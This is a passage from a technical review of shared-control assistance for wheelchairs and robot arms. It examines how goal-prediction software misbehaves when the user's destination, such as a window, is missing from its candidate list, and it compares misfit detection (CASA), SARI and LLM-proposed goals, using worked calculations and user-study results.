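Argall (2016), in *Modular and Adaptive Wheelchair Automation*, combined live doorway detection with a choice among goals, on a mobile robot with a wheelchair base. Her method scores each detected door separately:

confidence = perception confidence × [w × 2 ÷ (1 + e^angle) + (1 − w) × 2 ÷ (1 + e^distance)]

Perception confidence is the detector's estimate of how likely it is that the door exists. The angle is between the chair's heading and the direction to the next point it must reach to get through the door, and the distance is how far away that point is, in metres. The weight w equals the distance up to 1 metre and stays at 1 beyond that, so only the angle matters until the chair is within 1 metre of the point.

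These scores don't have to add up to one. With the angle in radians, a clearly detected door 30 degrees off the chair's heading scores 0.74 from any distance over 1 metre. That score stays the same until the angle changes, whereas the belief kept rising with every push. If every door is at least 120 degrees off, no score is above 0.22. A door becomes the active goal only if its score passes a threshold and beats the runner-up by a set margin. Otherwise, the system uses the point the chair would reach in three seconds if it followed the user's recent commands.

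So this method can leave every door inactive, which the belief calculation can't do by itself. But a low threshold would still activate a door beside the window, and the consequences could be worse than a drift to one side. In one of Argall's control settings, the user has control while moving the joystick, and the machine takes over when the user lets go. If the user stopped at the window and let go while the door was the active goal, the chair would drive off through the doorway. Another setting treats letting go as a command to stop, which is much safer for someone whose destination isn't on the list.

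### New places, but the same kinds of place

A chair with these detectors can enter an unfamiliar building and add doorways and tables to its list as it goes, which is an improvement for a person who visits many buildings. The Sydney chair would need a new map and a new log of the user's habits there, and the SmartWheeler would need someone to supply the goals.

The programmers decided in advance what kinds of place could be goals. There is no detector for a window, a friend or a patch of sun, so none of these will ever join the list, however often the user goes there. The docking software also leaves out the corners of tables because Jain and Argall thought users were unlikely to want them, although a corner can be a good place to sit and talk. Coffee tables are excluded because they are too low.

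A doorway can also be missing from the list if it is closed, out of range or behind the chair. The window could be listed by mistake. Derry and Argall found that beyond 75 degrees to one side, their software couldn't tell a doorway from a slightly recessed window. The user's destination would then be on the list, but as a doorway, and the chair would try to drive through it.

Adding detectors helps only with the kinds of object they cover, and a longer list can be harder to choose from. *Towards BCI-actuated smart wheelchair system* describes a wheelchair that a user controls through brain signals, with people among the possible goals. The system ranks people above chairs and nearer objects above more distant ones, then keeps only the first six, so a friend across a crowded room could be left off the list. Language and vision models can name many more kinds of object, but they may still not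 identify a patch of sun on an empty floor as a possible destination.

### Unfamiliar surroundings

In *An Activity-Theoretic Approach to Intention Estimation* (2008), Jipp, Bartolein and Badreddin objected more broadly that probabilistic predictors rely on low-level information, such as past steering, and don't account for what the user is thinking. The predictors might therefore transfer poorly to unknown environments and leave users there without suitable support. In a familiar place people repeat actions that have worked before, but in a new one they explore, and some of what they do isn't directed at their goal.

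If that is right, a better list would solve only part of the problem, because someone who turns towards a doorway just to see what is behind it gives the software the same evidence as someone who wants to go through.

To test their account of behaviour, Jipp and colleagues asked 13 wheelchair users to do four unfamiliar gardening tasks, such as sowing seeds and potting seedlings. The share of actions irrelevant to the task fell as the participants gained experience. The number of times they changed strategy rose and then fell. Both changes were statistically significant.

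This supports the idea that people act less predictably when a task is new, but it is weak evidence about wheelchairs because the participants were working with soil and pots, and the study didn't test a goal predictor. The irrelevant actions also included mistakes, such as covering a pot with soil when it needed damp newspaper. Participants got to know the tasks and the surroundings at the same time, so the study can't separate the two effects.

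The objection applies most clearly to the Sydney chair, which has information about only one building and one person's habits. Derry and Argall's design does not need a map, but it still treats every turn as a move towards some goal.

### How often the destination is unlisted

None of these wheelchair studies reports sending a user to an unlisted place, and none records how often daily trips end at one. The Sydney researchers' claim that users have a known set of destinations is plausible for someone who spends most days at home, but the researchers assumed it when they simulated trips.

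Whether a list is worth having depends on the missing figure, the share of trips to unlisted places. Suppose help saves 10 seconds on a trip to a listed place but adds 40 seconds on a trip anywhere else, because the user has to fight it. The list then saves time overall only if fewer than one trip in five is to an unlisted place. If a designer cut the delay from a wrong guess to 10 seconds, that limit would rise to one in two. Without a record of real trips, nobody can say whether a list would save a given user time. For people who tire easily, the effort of fighting the help matters as well as the time.

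### Wheelchairs in 2025 and 2026

The CoNav Chair combines the user's control signals with autonomous navigation inside an area the system has already mapped (*CoNav Chair*, January 2025). A follow-up paper, also called *CoNav Chair* (July 2025), compared manual, autonomous and shared control with 21 participants, none of whom had an impairment. It reported that shared control was the most usable of the three in a constrained indoor space.

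*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) presents a learned navigation system that combines goal estimation, planning and blending in one model. The system predicts the user's next intended action from past movement and the surroundings, so it does not have to start by choosing among named places.

Argall's laboratory has moved further from its earlier designs. In 2026, Loke, Goh and colleagues argued in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* that assumptions about a user's goals may not hold from one task, day or control device to the next. They knew of two commercial products, the Smile Smart System and LUCI, that assist with driving without changes to the building. LUCI limits the user's commands near obstacles and drop-offs. Loke and colleagues built their own assistance on top of it and tried the combination with four people with different impairments.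 Their assistance changes the user's direction only when a command would be unsafe. It doesn't try to work out where the user is going, so it has no list of goals that could leave out the window.

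## A test in which the assistance did not know the target

None of the wheelchair trials sent anyone to an unlisted destination, but Aronson and Short ran an equivalent test with a robot arm in their 2024 study of user adaptation. They asked passers-by to pick up a cup while the assistance pulled the arm towards three arbitrary points around the cups, which were its only candidate goals.

The arm stood on a table in a public walkway for a day, above two cups of sweets. Participants steered the gripper horizontally with a joystick and could go for either cup. When they pressed a button, the arm descended steadily, and they could keep steering as it came down. The gripper closed at a fixed height. If it caught a cup, the arm poured out the sweets and the participant kept them.

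Thirty people provided usable data. Each had eight tries, in two sets of four, with no practice beforehand. The three listed points formed a triangle around both cups, and the triangle flipped between the sets.

The software used a simplified form of Javdani and colleagues' averaging method, scaled the resulting command to full length, then blended it with the user's command.

Everyone began with an assistance share of 0.5. Because people's skill varied widely, Aronson and Short chose each person's share for the second set based on how many times they had succeeded in the first.

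| Set and level | Assistance share | Arm speed (baseline = 1) | Participants | Successful tries | Average time of a successful try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, baseline | 0.5 | 1 | All 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Second set, easier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 16 with no success or one | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
| Second set, baseline | 0.5 | 1 | 9 with two successes | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
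| Second set, harder | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 with three or four successes | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

Seven people failed all four of their first tries, but everyone grasped a cup at least once in the eight.

### How people worked round the pull

Aronson and Short concluded that people can override assistance that conflicts with their goal. They argued that if someone ignored the pull while steering, it would carry the arm away from the cups, so people who succeeded must have adjusted to it.

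That argument is weaker at the baseline level than at the harder one. With a share of 0.5, someone who keeps pushing fully towards the cup never loses ground, so they could get there without any new strategy. Staying there is more difficult, because they have to keep pushing fully against a steady pull, whereas without assistance they could let go of the joystick above the cup. At the easier level, a quarter of a full push is enough to hold the arm still. At the harder level, even a full push cancels only a quarter of the pull, so people couldn't succeed by force alone. The successes at that level are the best evidence that people learned to use the assistance's own behaviour.

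The five people at the harder level had only ten successes there, and one person made four of them. The totals imply that each of the five had exactly three successes in the first set, so the best participant, who succeeded seven times out of eight overall, must have had four at the harder level. The other four people succeeded in 6 of 16 attempts at that level.

Several participants said their strategy was to steady the arm above a cup before pressing the button. One said they could usually place it so well that they "didn't need to touch the analog stick" during the descent. These participants had found places where the arm hovered because the pulls towards the listed points roughly cancelled out. Aronson and Short hadn't designed these places into the assistance.

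Another participant began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. This is a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar machine, but the software treated those movements as evidence about the goal.

People improved slightly with practice. Aronson and Short compared the first two tries of each set with the last two, so that both halves had the same mix of levels. Successes rose from 60 of 120 in the earlier tries to 69 of 120 in the later ones, an average gain of 0.3 per person (95 percent confidence interval 0.038 to 0.56). Thirteen people had one more success in the later tries, four had one fewer, and 13 had the same number. Almost nobody failed at the easier level, so there was little room for improvement there. But the nine people who stayed at the baseline level went from 18 successes in the first set to 16 in the second, perhaps partly because the triangle had flipped.

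### Why most of the first tries failed

The same results look much worse to someone who needs the arm. About two thirds of the tries in the first set failed, even though the task only required moving the arm above a cup and keeping it there.

The experiment can't show how many of these failures the assistance caused, because nobody tried the task without it. Beginners with no practice might often have missed the cup anyway, since the gripper closed whether they were ready or not.

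The easier level gives a partial answer. The 16 people at that level succeeded on 9 of their 64 tries in the first set, and then on 61 of 64. Aronson and Short had picked them for their low scores, so some would probably have improved by chance, and they had also had four tries to learn. But neither seems enough to explain a rise from 14 to 95 percent. Their successful tries were also the quickest of all, although the arm moved at half speed.

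The weaker pull and the slower arm probably account for most of the rise, but they changed together. If the speed setting scaled both commands equally, the machine's pull fell to a fifth of its baseline strength and the user's command fell to four fifths. The speed setting also scaled the reward the software used to calculate its belief, so it may have affected how quickly that belief changed.

Only the five best participants took part in the harder level, and their successes fell from 15 of 20 in the first set to 10 of 20 with the stronger pull. The higher overall success rate at the harder level (50 percent, compared with 35 percent in the first set) therefore does not show that the stronger pull was harmless.

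Participants had often watched others before their own turn, so even the first set doesn't show how complete beginners would do. Aronson and Short acknowledged this and said the study is best understood as showing that people can override conflicting assistance. It doesn't measure precisely how they adapt.

### A later study with unassisted control

*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) added the missing comparison. In one task, 18 people had to use a robot arm to reach between two objects and grasp a third behind those two. The assistance had only the two front objects on its list of candidate goals.

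Each person did the task without assistance, with the listed-goal assistance, and with a version that used a camera to find the objects. The order was random, the arm's speed was the same throughout, and participants didn't know which version they were using. The machine's share of control rose with its confidence, up to 0.8. The confidence score weighted nearness at 0.7 and agreement with the user's push at 0.3, so it stayed high as the gripper passed between the two wrong objects.

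Participants did significantly better with no assistance than with the listed-goal assistance. They also rated the two very differently on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average rating in the task with the missing target | No assistance | Listed-goal assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Trust in the robot's behaviour | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Speed | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Feeling of control | 5.8 | 4.1 |

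Nobody preferred the assistance that considered only the listed goals, while 38 percent preferred no assistance. One participant thought the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" The arm was alternating between the two listed objects, much as the wheelchair in the earlier example would turn from the doorway to the desk. Belsare and colleagues believed that users could complete the task only because the machine never had full control. In a 2026 study of a robot arm, users similarly told Fu and colleagues that one of the comparison methods "often resisted their inputs".

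Belsare and colleagues designed this task to be easy to do by hand and hard for the listed-goal assistance, so it is close to a worst case. In another task, the list was right at the start but went out of date as objects moved, and the listed-goal assistance was still faster and took less effort than no assistance. A slightly wrong position for a desk may do much less harm than leaving the window off the list, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

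Only one person using the listed-goal assistance failed the task whose target was not on the list, far fewer than in the cup experiment. Time pressure probably explains much of the difference. Belsare and colleagues let users decide when to close the gripper, while Aronson and Short's arm kept descending once the user pressed the button. A wheelchair user on the way to a window can usually take extra time, but someone trying to get into a lift before the doors close may not have it.

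### How adaptation changes the evidence

When people adapt to assistance, their inputs no longer fit the assumptions built into the software. In the same paper, Aronson and Short showed this with a computer game in which 24 people steered a ball to pop bubbles. Every bubble was on the list of goals, and people popped more of them with assistance, but they also steered differently. When the machine had full control of the movement and used the key presses only to infer the goal, ten people described pressing keys more or less at random, compared with one under direct control.

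The wheelchair user who steers to the right of the window to cancel the pull toward the doorway is also adapting sensibly, but this steering gives the software misleading evidence that the desk is the destination.

Showing users the probability the software assigns to each goal might help. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, displayed these probabilities as percentages to 25 people online and ten using a real robot arm. With the display, people were more likely to intervene when the prediction was wrong and to give up control when it was right.

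Hoegerman and colleagues then changed the belief calculation to account for this. If the display shows a high probability for a goal and the user keeps pushing the joystick, the push counts against that goal. In the window example, this would lower the belief in the doorway, but the probability could only move to the desk or the charging point. Their method also treats letting go as a sign that the prediction is right, so a user who let go because they had reached the window would seem to be agreeing to go through the doorway.

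Behaving predictably may matter as much as predicting the user's goal correctly. In *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024), a study from Aronson and Short's group, 18 people watered flowers with a robot arm trained to carry a cup without spilling. The users tilted the cup while the arm moved it along the flower bed. Because the training had penalised spilling, a tilted cup could make the arm behave erratically. One version of the software avoided this by moving the arm as if it were in the most similar situation the user had seen before. People did better with this version, and their success correlated strongly with how well the arm met their expectations.

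So people can use a machine for a goal its designers didn't foresee if they can predict what it will do next. But Sheidlower and colleagues gave the user and the machine separate movements to control, so neither had to counteract the other. In a wheelchair with blended steering, both control the same movement.

### From a cup to a wheelchair

Of the 30 people in the cup experiment, 26 were students and 21 were aged 18 to 24. Most presumably had full control of their hands. Someone who can move a joystick only a quarter of the way would find the baseline share of 0.5 as hard to overcome as the students found the harder level, because in both cases the user's strongest push cancels only a quarter of the pull. A person who uses head switches might not be able to make the small corrections that kept the arm above the cup.

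The hovering strategy may not work for a wheelchair either. The cups were inside the triangle of listed points, but the window in the earlier example is outside the region where Aronson and Short found that the machine can settle. The user would have to hold the chair at the window against the pull of the assistance or, if the design allows it, let go of the joystick to stop. The arm could also correct a sideways drift directly, which most wheelchairs can't.

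Participants could experiment safely because the researchers reset the arm after a failed grasp and let them try again. Mistakes in a wheelchair can be more dangerous, since a failed turn can end against a wall or at the top of a flight of stairs.

A wheelchair user has more time to learn than the participants did. They had about ten minutes with the arm, and the listed points moved halfway through. A person at home might use the same chair for months, and the doorways stay where they are. But neither experiment followed anyone for that long, and a user who can learn to overcome the pull may still find it tiring to do so several times a day.

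*Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) gives some idea of how people with limited upper-limb mobility experience shared control. Participants tried it on a robot arm at a fair, where the software kept suggesting new directions of movement. Most found it strenuous at first but liked it better after brief training. The two who already steered their wheelchairs with smart glasses and head movements had the least difficulty. Some participants struggled to keep track of the suggestions and wanted a manual option, which the study didn't offer.

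## Handing back control when no listed goal fits

The people in the cup experiment had to work against the assistance because the software always steered by its listed goals, however badly they fitted. The software could instead check whether any listed goal explains the user's steering well enough, and let the user drive if none does. This check, called misfit detection, could let a chair stop pulling towards the doorway without having to identify the window as the user's destination.

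### Estimating how well a goal fits

Most goal predictors fix β, the steering-accuracy parameter, in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) instead estimates it from people's behaviour. A goal explains someone's input well if a high β fits that input. If only low values fit for every listed goal, the true goal is probably not on the list. The paper calls this estimate situational confidence and builds on earlier research into predicting where pedestrians will walk.

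Their robot arm was learning how people wanted it to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, rather than which place they wanted to reach. It could represent only three preferences: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right preference. Confidence in all three preferences was low when people kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the software couldn't represent.

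Zurek and colleagues, who included Bobu, adapted the idea to shared control and called the result Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA). For each listed goal, the software makes a separate estimate of β, written β̂. It starts by working out how wasteful the user's route would be if they were heading for that goal:

excess cost = cost of the route so far + lowest possible cost from here to the goal − lowest possible cost from the start to the goal

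When the goal is a place, the cost can be the wheelchair's distance from it, summed over all time steps. A user who drives straight to the doorway has an excess cost of zero, and any detour raises it. Dragan and Srinivasa used the same comparison to predict which goal the user wanted. CASA also uses it to judge whether even the most likely goal fits well.

The software then finds the β that makes the user's route most probable for that goal. A higher β makes any excess cost count more heavily against the route. But it also concentrates the probability on routes close to the best one, which favours a user who has steered well. On a logarithmic scale, and after some approximation, the two effects are:

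log probability of the route = (tk ÷ 2) × log β − β × excess cost + a constant

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of movements the user controls, which is two for a chair that drives and turns. The probability is highest where the two effects balance, which is where tk ÷ 2β equals the excess cost. Zurek and colleagues also assumed in advance that high values of β are less likely than low ones, which adds a constant, λ, to the excess cost:

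β̂ = tk ÷ (2 × (λ + excess cost))

λ prevents a perfectly straight route from giving an infinite β̂ from the first moment, so confidence has to build up. If k is 2 and λ is 5, even a perfect driver needs more than five time steps to get β̂ above 1. Because t is in the numerator, the estimate depends on the average excess cost per step, so small errors don't count as a misfit just because they add up over a long trip.

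For the likeliest goal, β̂ then sets the machine's share of control:

assistance share = 1 − min(1, 1 ÷ β̂)

The table shows the result after 10 time steps, with k at 2 and λ at 0.

| Excess cost | β̂ | Assistance share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9 |

With these settings, help starts only when the excess cost averages less than 1 per time step. That cut-off is arbitrary because it depends on the units. If a designer measured distance in centimetres instead of metres, every excess cost would be 100 times larger, and almost all real steering would look like a misfit. Bobu and colleagues similarly noted that only the relative size of their β estimates matters, and they suggested setting the threshold with a few simulated routes.

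Systems can also respond to low confidence in opposite ways. In another of Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the arm carried the cup by itself and people pushed it to correct its path. If the software couldn't explain a push, it learned little from it and largely kept to its plan. CASA gives the user control instead. CASA's response is better for a wheelchair, because an unexplained push may be the only sign that the user wants to go somewhere else.

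### Tests on a simulated arm

Zurek and colleagues first tested CASA with expert steering. When the user's goal was on the list, its β̂ rose over time and CASA gradually took more control. When the goal was missing, β̂ stayed low for both listed goals, even as the belief in one of them went to 1, and CASA left the user in full control throughout.

They then ran a study with 11 people. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, participants steered a simulated arm with a keyboard instead of a real one with a joystick. Participants did three tasks: reaching a listed goal, reaching an unlisted goal, and pouring from a cup at an unlisted place. The study compared CASA against both no assistance and ordinary blending, using the nearness rule described earlier. It measured effort by the number of key presses and error by the distance from a reference path that participants saw beforehand.

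| Task | CASA compared with ordinary blending | CASA compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goal | No worse in effort or error | Less effort and less error |
| Unlisted goal and pouring, before learning | Less effort and less error | About the same |

Misfit detection removed most of the harm caused by a missing goal and still helped people reach listed ones. When the goal was not listed, however, people rated CASA about as poorly as the other methods for understanding what they wanted, reducing effort and being useful, which is fair because the software was no longer helping them.

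A third measure, efficiency, was misleading. It summed the squared speeds along the path, so smooth movements scored well. On the pouring task, ordinary blending scored better than the other methods because it carried people smoothly to the wrong goal and kept them from pouring. A wheelchair trial could mislead in the same way, because a chair that takes its user through the doorway may move more smoothly than one whose user steers unaided to the window. A trial therefore also has to record whether people got where they wanted to go.

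The test favoured CASA in one respect, because both unlisted tasks took the arm near a listed goal, where the nearness rule does the most harm. The participants were aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background. A key press gives a clean signal in one direction, so the study shows little about people whose inputs are unsteady.

### Learning the missing goal

If β̂ is below a threshold for every listed goal, the software can prompt the user to demonstrate the unlisted goal. In the study, participants gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task. The software then used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrated routes close to optimal. The listed goals are also cost functions, so the software can add the new one to the list and calculate β̂ for it in the same way.

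The benefit depended on the task. For the unlisted goal, people pressed fewer keys with assistance than without it, but their error and efficiency didn't improve. For pouring, which is harder to do without assistance, both effort and efficiency improved. People's ratings rose on both tasks once the software had learned them.

For a wheelchair, five demonstrations would mean that someone who finds driving difficult has to drive to the window five times without help, which is a lot to ask just to record a position. The user could instead save the place after one visit, much as people could add a goal to the SmartWheeler by marking it on a map. Demonstrations make more sense where the route itself is difficult, such as when reversing into a lift or lining up beside a bed, but they don't help with a place the user visits only once.

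### Learning every task from use

*SARI* (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction; Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses no fixed list of goals. Its robot arm records what the user does each time and gradually learns to take over the parts that recur. It learns from ordinary use, so it doesn't need to ask for demonstrations. The method extends one from *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021).

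SARI uses three neural networks. One guesses the task from the user's inputs, and another proposes the movement the user previously made in similar situations. The third, called the discriminator, estimates whether the current input resembles anything in the recordings. The designers trained it on real recordings and on distorted copies, which served as examples of unfamiliar behaviour. Its output sets the assistance share, so the arm should help with familiar tasks and leave the user in control on new ones.

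In Jonnavittula and colleagues' first study with a real robot arm, 10 people reached for objects and opened a drawer. In one example, a user tried to open the drawer with ordinary goal prediction, which had only a notepad and a roll of tape on its list. The software assigned high confidence to the notepad beside the drawer, and the attempt ended in deadlock. SARI at first left people to open the drawer themselves. After it had learned from six attempts, they spent a significantly smaller share of the time steering.

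A second study, with 10 other people, tested whether the arm would hand back control. The tasks were dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring soup into the pan and stirring with a spatula. Participants poured when the software had learned only dropping, and stirred when it had learned only dropping and pouring. Each person tried each new task three times each with SARI, CASA and no assistance, for 30 attempts per method and task. The machine's share of control could not exceed 0.6.

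On both new tasks, CASA's average share stayed close to that maximum, and people took significantly longer with it than with the other methods. SARI's average share was significantly lower. Nine of the 10 participants liked SARI best.

This is the opposite of what Zurek and colleagues found for CASA. One possible reason is that SARI's designers wrote their own version of CASA and had it learn every task from expert demonstrations. Their version also worked against the user significantly more than SARI did on familiar tasks, which suggests that it had learned those tasks poorly. The tasks also overlap. Dropping a lemon and pouring soup both begin with picking something up and carrying it to the middle of the pan, so for much of the way a person who is about to pour looks like one who is about to drop something. The study therefore shows that CASA's success in detecting a missing goal depends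 on how well the listed tasks are modelled and how different the new task is, but it doesn't show that CASA can't detect one.

Jonnavittula and colleagues chose the limit of 0.6 so that the user could always steer. By the earlier calculation for commands of equal length, the limit should have been below 0.5. They also worked out how far from a new goal the robot could come to rest if the discriminator wrongly recognised an old one. Suppose the user and the machine each give a command proportional to the distance left to their own goal. The two commands cancel at a point between the goals:

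distance from the new goal = assistance share × distance between the new goal and the old one

If the window and the doorway are both 4 metres from the chair and 30 degrees apart, they are 2.1 metres from each other. At a share of 0.6, the chair would stop about 1.2 metres from the window. That distance shrinks when the discriminator's confidence is lower. In the analysis, the error was greatest when the new goal was close to an old one but not the same, as the window is to the doorway.

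The software may also get worse at recognising new tasks as it learns more. In simulated use, SARI's accuracy changed little as the number of learned goals rose to 20. But its performance fell as the number of more complex skills grew to eight, partly because the arm passed through similar positions during different skills. This problem would often arise with a wheelchair, since trips to many rooms may begin along the same corridor.

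In a pilot study, one disabled person who regularly uses robot arms operated the arm over the internet, using a wheelchair joystick to move a cursor. SARI reduced the time spent steering, but it had already learned both tasks, so the pilot didn't test whether SARI would hand back control.

### When poor steering looks like a missing goal

The main objection to misfit detection is that someone steering badly towards a listed goal can look just like someone steering well towards an unlisted one. CASA's formula shows this in the window example. Suppose three people start from the same point. One drives straight to the doorway and another straight to the window. The third wants the doorway but can't hold a direction, and zigzags between 45 degrees left and right of the direct line. The chair moves 25 centimetres in each half-second step, the cost is distance in metres, and λ is 5. The table gives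 β̂ for the doorway.

| Time steps | Straight to the doorway | Straight to the window | Zigzag to the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 2.40 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 3.20 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The accurate driver gets help towards the doorway, with a share of 0.38 after eight steps and 0.69 on arrival. The person heading for the window correctly gets no help. The person who zigzags also gets none in these 16 steps, although they want a listed goal and need help the most.

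Changing λ or the scale of the cost wouldn't solve this. For the first eight steps, the route to the window has a lower excess cost for the doorway than the zigzag route does, so any setting that helped the zigzagging driver during those steps would steer the other driver towards the doorway even more strongly. By the time the window route's excess cost is clearly higher, the person who wants the window has reached it.

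A "none of these" option, the "somewhere else" entry considered earlier, has the same weakness. It gains on a listed goal when the user's pushes miss that goal by more than a certain angle:

cosine of the angle = (1 ÷ β) × log of the average of exp(β × cos x) over all directions x

The average makes the comparison fair because the listed goal and "none of these" then each spread the same total probability over all directions. The angle depends only on β. If all entries start with equal probability and the pushes keep the same direction, "none of these" becomes the most probable entry only when the pushes point more than this angle away from every listed goal.

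| β | Typical steering error that this β assumes | Miss needed for "none of these" to win |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49° | 66° |
| 5 | 27° | 49° |
| 10 | 19° | 37° |
| 20 | 13° | 28° |

The window is 30 degrees from the doorway, so of these settings only β = 20 would detect that the doorway is the wrong goal. Even then the margin is small, and after five pushes "none of these" has a probability of only 0.79. The setting also assumes that the user typically steers within about 13 degrees of the right direction.

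β = 20 would be a bad choice for someone whose typical error is 49 degrees. Even when they wanted the doorway, each push would on average cut its odds against "none of these" by a factor of nearly 40, and the chair would soon stop helping with trips to listed goals. At β = 2, each of their pushes would raise the doorway's odds by a factor of about 1.8 on average. But each push from someone steering steadily toward the window would raise them by a factor of 2.5, so after the same number of pushes, the software would typically give the doorway higher odds for that person than for the one going to the doorway.

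Misfit detection therefore works worst for people who steer least accurately. A designer can choose whether the chair more often pulls these users towards the wrong place or fails to help them reach the right one. Losing help can also be serious, because a person who can't get through a doorway unaided may be stuck there.

### How the designers answer

Zurek and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem. They wrote that their estimates tolerated some poor steering, but that an operator whose steering was very noisy might appear to be attempting a new goal while trying to reach a known one. They didn't test how noisy the steering would have to be for this to happen.

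Bobu and colleagues described the opposite mistake, in which the software treats a missing goal as slight noise. It happened in their experiment when people started from a different position. They were still keeping the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these paths, the software inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A wheelchair would make the same mistake on a trip to the window that starts in line with the doorway.

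Their answer was to gather more, and more varied, evidence, because a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it. Trips to the window from several parts of the room would eventually show that the user wasn't heading for the doorway. This could help a chair learn over weeks, but it can't protect the user on the first trip.

They also admitted that their method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave. In one test, the best path by the software's measure was to lower the cup to the table at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt more natural, so their movements looked noisy even though the software's model included the table. The software could identify the right preference from all 12 demonstrations together, but not clearly from a single one. A wheelchair user who swings wide to line up with a door could look like a poor driver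 for the same reason.

Bobu and colleagues' experiments with corrections suggest a partial remedy. They recorded β̂ for pushes that they knew the software could explain and for pushes that it couldn't, then used both sets of values to judge new pushes. A therapist could calibrate a wheelchair similarly by asking the user to drive to several listed places and several unlisted ones. The threshold would then reflect how that person steers, but it still couldn't separate the two cases where their β̂ values overlap, as they do for most of the trip in the three-driver example.

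SARI learns from the user's own records, so it gets some of this calibration automatically. Jonnavittula and colleagues tested it with a simulated user who made increasingly large random errors. The arm had learned to open a drawer but had never reached for a cup. As the errors grew, it still reduced the user's effort in opening the drawer, and reaching for the cup took no more effort than it did without assistance. This is the most direct evidence against the objection, but the simulated errors averaged out to zero, unlike those of a person whose hand always pulls to one side or who steers less accurately when tired.

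The stability analysis is also less reassuring for people with poor control. If someone's past steering was inaccurate, the robot could end up further from a new goal, because a wider range of inputs looks familiar. In a one-dimensional case with two goals 2 metres apart and a current user error of 0.5 metres, increasing the error in past steering from 0.5 to 1.5 metres raises the limit on the final error from about 1 centimetre to about 20.

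The pattern of errors may be more informative than their size. The zigzagging driver's pushes fall on both sides of the doorway, while the other driver's all fall on the side nearer the window. Excess cost adds up the waste regardless of side. A detector that also checked whether the errors were consistently to one side could distinguish these two drivers after a few pushes, but it would still misjudge a user whose hand pulls steadily to the right.

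Recent work still treats noise as a central problem. *Robot Trajectron V2* describes a dilemma for a mobile robot with two possible goals. If the software filters out an unexpected command as noise, the user may end up at the wrong goal, but if it follows every command, the noise goes uncorrected. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) proposes arranging the objects in a workspace so that noisy joystick inputs still distinguish between them. Under its model of joystick noise, the system identifies the correct goal with at least the probability the designer chooses. This could work for tea bags on a table, one of the paper's examples, but not for fixed destinations such as a window and a doorway.

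Even with a perfect detector, the user would still have to do all the steering to an unlisted place. Fu and colleagues instead tried to add the missing goal to the list while the user was still on the way there.

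## Proposing new candidate goals during the task

Fu and colleagues used a large language model (LLM), which is software trained on a vast amount of writing to generate text, in place of a fixed set of candidate goals for their robot arm. The LLM proposes goals from a description of the scene and revises them during the task. If this worked on a wheelchair, the LLM could add the window to the list while the user was still driving towards it.

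### Guesses that the software can replace

The method is a particle filter, a standard way to track something that a machine can't observe directly. It keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles. Each new observation raises the weights of the guesses that fit it and lowers the others. The filter also replaces its guesses as circumstances change, so it doesn't depend on the ones it started with.

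Here each particle is a guess at the user's hidden goal, made up of an action and an object, such as "open the oven". The particles' weights represent the belief. For each guess, the software works out how the arm would move to carry it out and compares that movement with the user's joystick input, averaged over one second. Bayes' rule then updates the weights, as it did for the doorway and the desk.

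The method's new feature is that it replaces its guesses about the user's goal during the task. Object-detection software turns the camera image into a text list of objects and their positions. The LLM uses this list and the goals the user has already completed or rejected to propose what the user might do next. After the user opens the oven, for instance, it might propose putting food inside. The LLM runs less often than the joystick loop, so the arm uses the current guesses until new ones arrive. Fu and colleagues treat ordinary goal prediction as a special case of their method, in which the proposals come only once, at the start.

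### When the list is long enough

To build a list, the software requests many proposals in parallel and groups those that name the same action and object. It then counts through them one at a time and stops when an estimate of their coverage reaches 0.95. The estimate is the Good–Turing formula, which statisticians use to judge how much a sample has missed:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once ÷ number of proposals so far)

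If many goals have been proposed only once, there are probably others that haven't been proposed yet. When the software stops counting proposals, it drops the goals proposed only once. The rest become the candidates, and each starts with a belief proportional to how often it was proposed.

Suppose an LLM makes 20 proposals for the room with the window. The first is a bookshelf, which never comes up again. Nine are the doorway, seven the desk and three the charging point. Coverage is then 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, so the proposals stop. The bookshelf is dropped, and the initial beliefs are 0.47 for the doorway, 0.37 for the desk and 0.16 for the charging point.

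But this coverage reflects only what the LLM tends to propose, and a user may want something else. If the LLM never proposes the window, coverage can still reach 0.95. A goal that it proposes only occasionally will usually be left out too. If one proposal in 50 were the window, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of coming up at least twice in 20 proposals. The paper also sets no minimum number of proposals. If the first two both name the doorway, the formula, taken literally, gives a coverage of 1, and the doorway would be the only candidate.

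### The rules applied to the window

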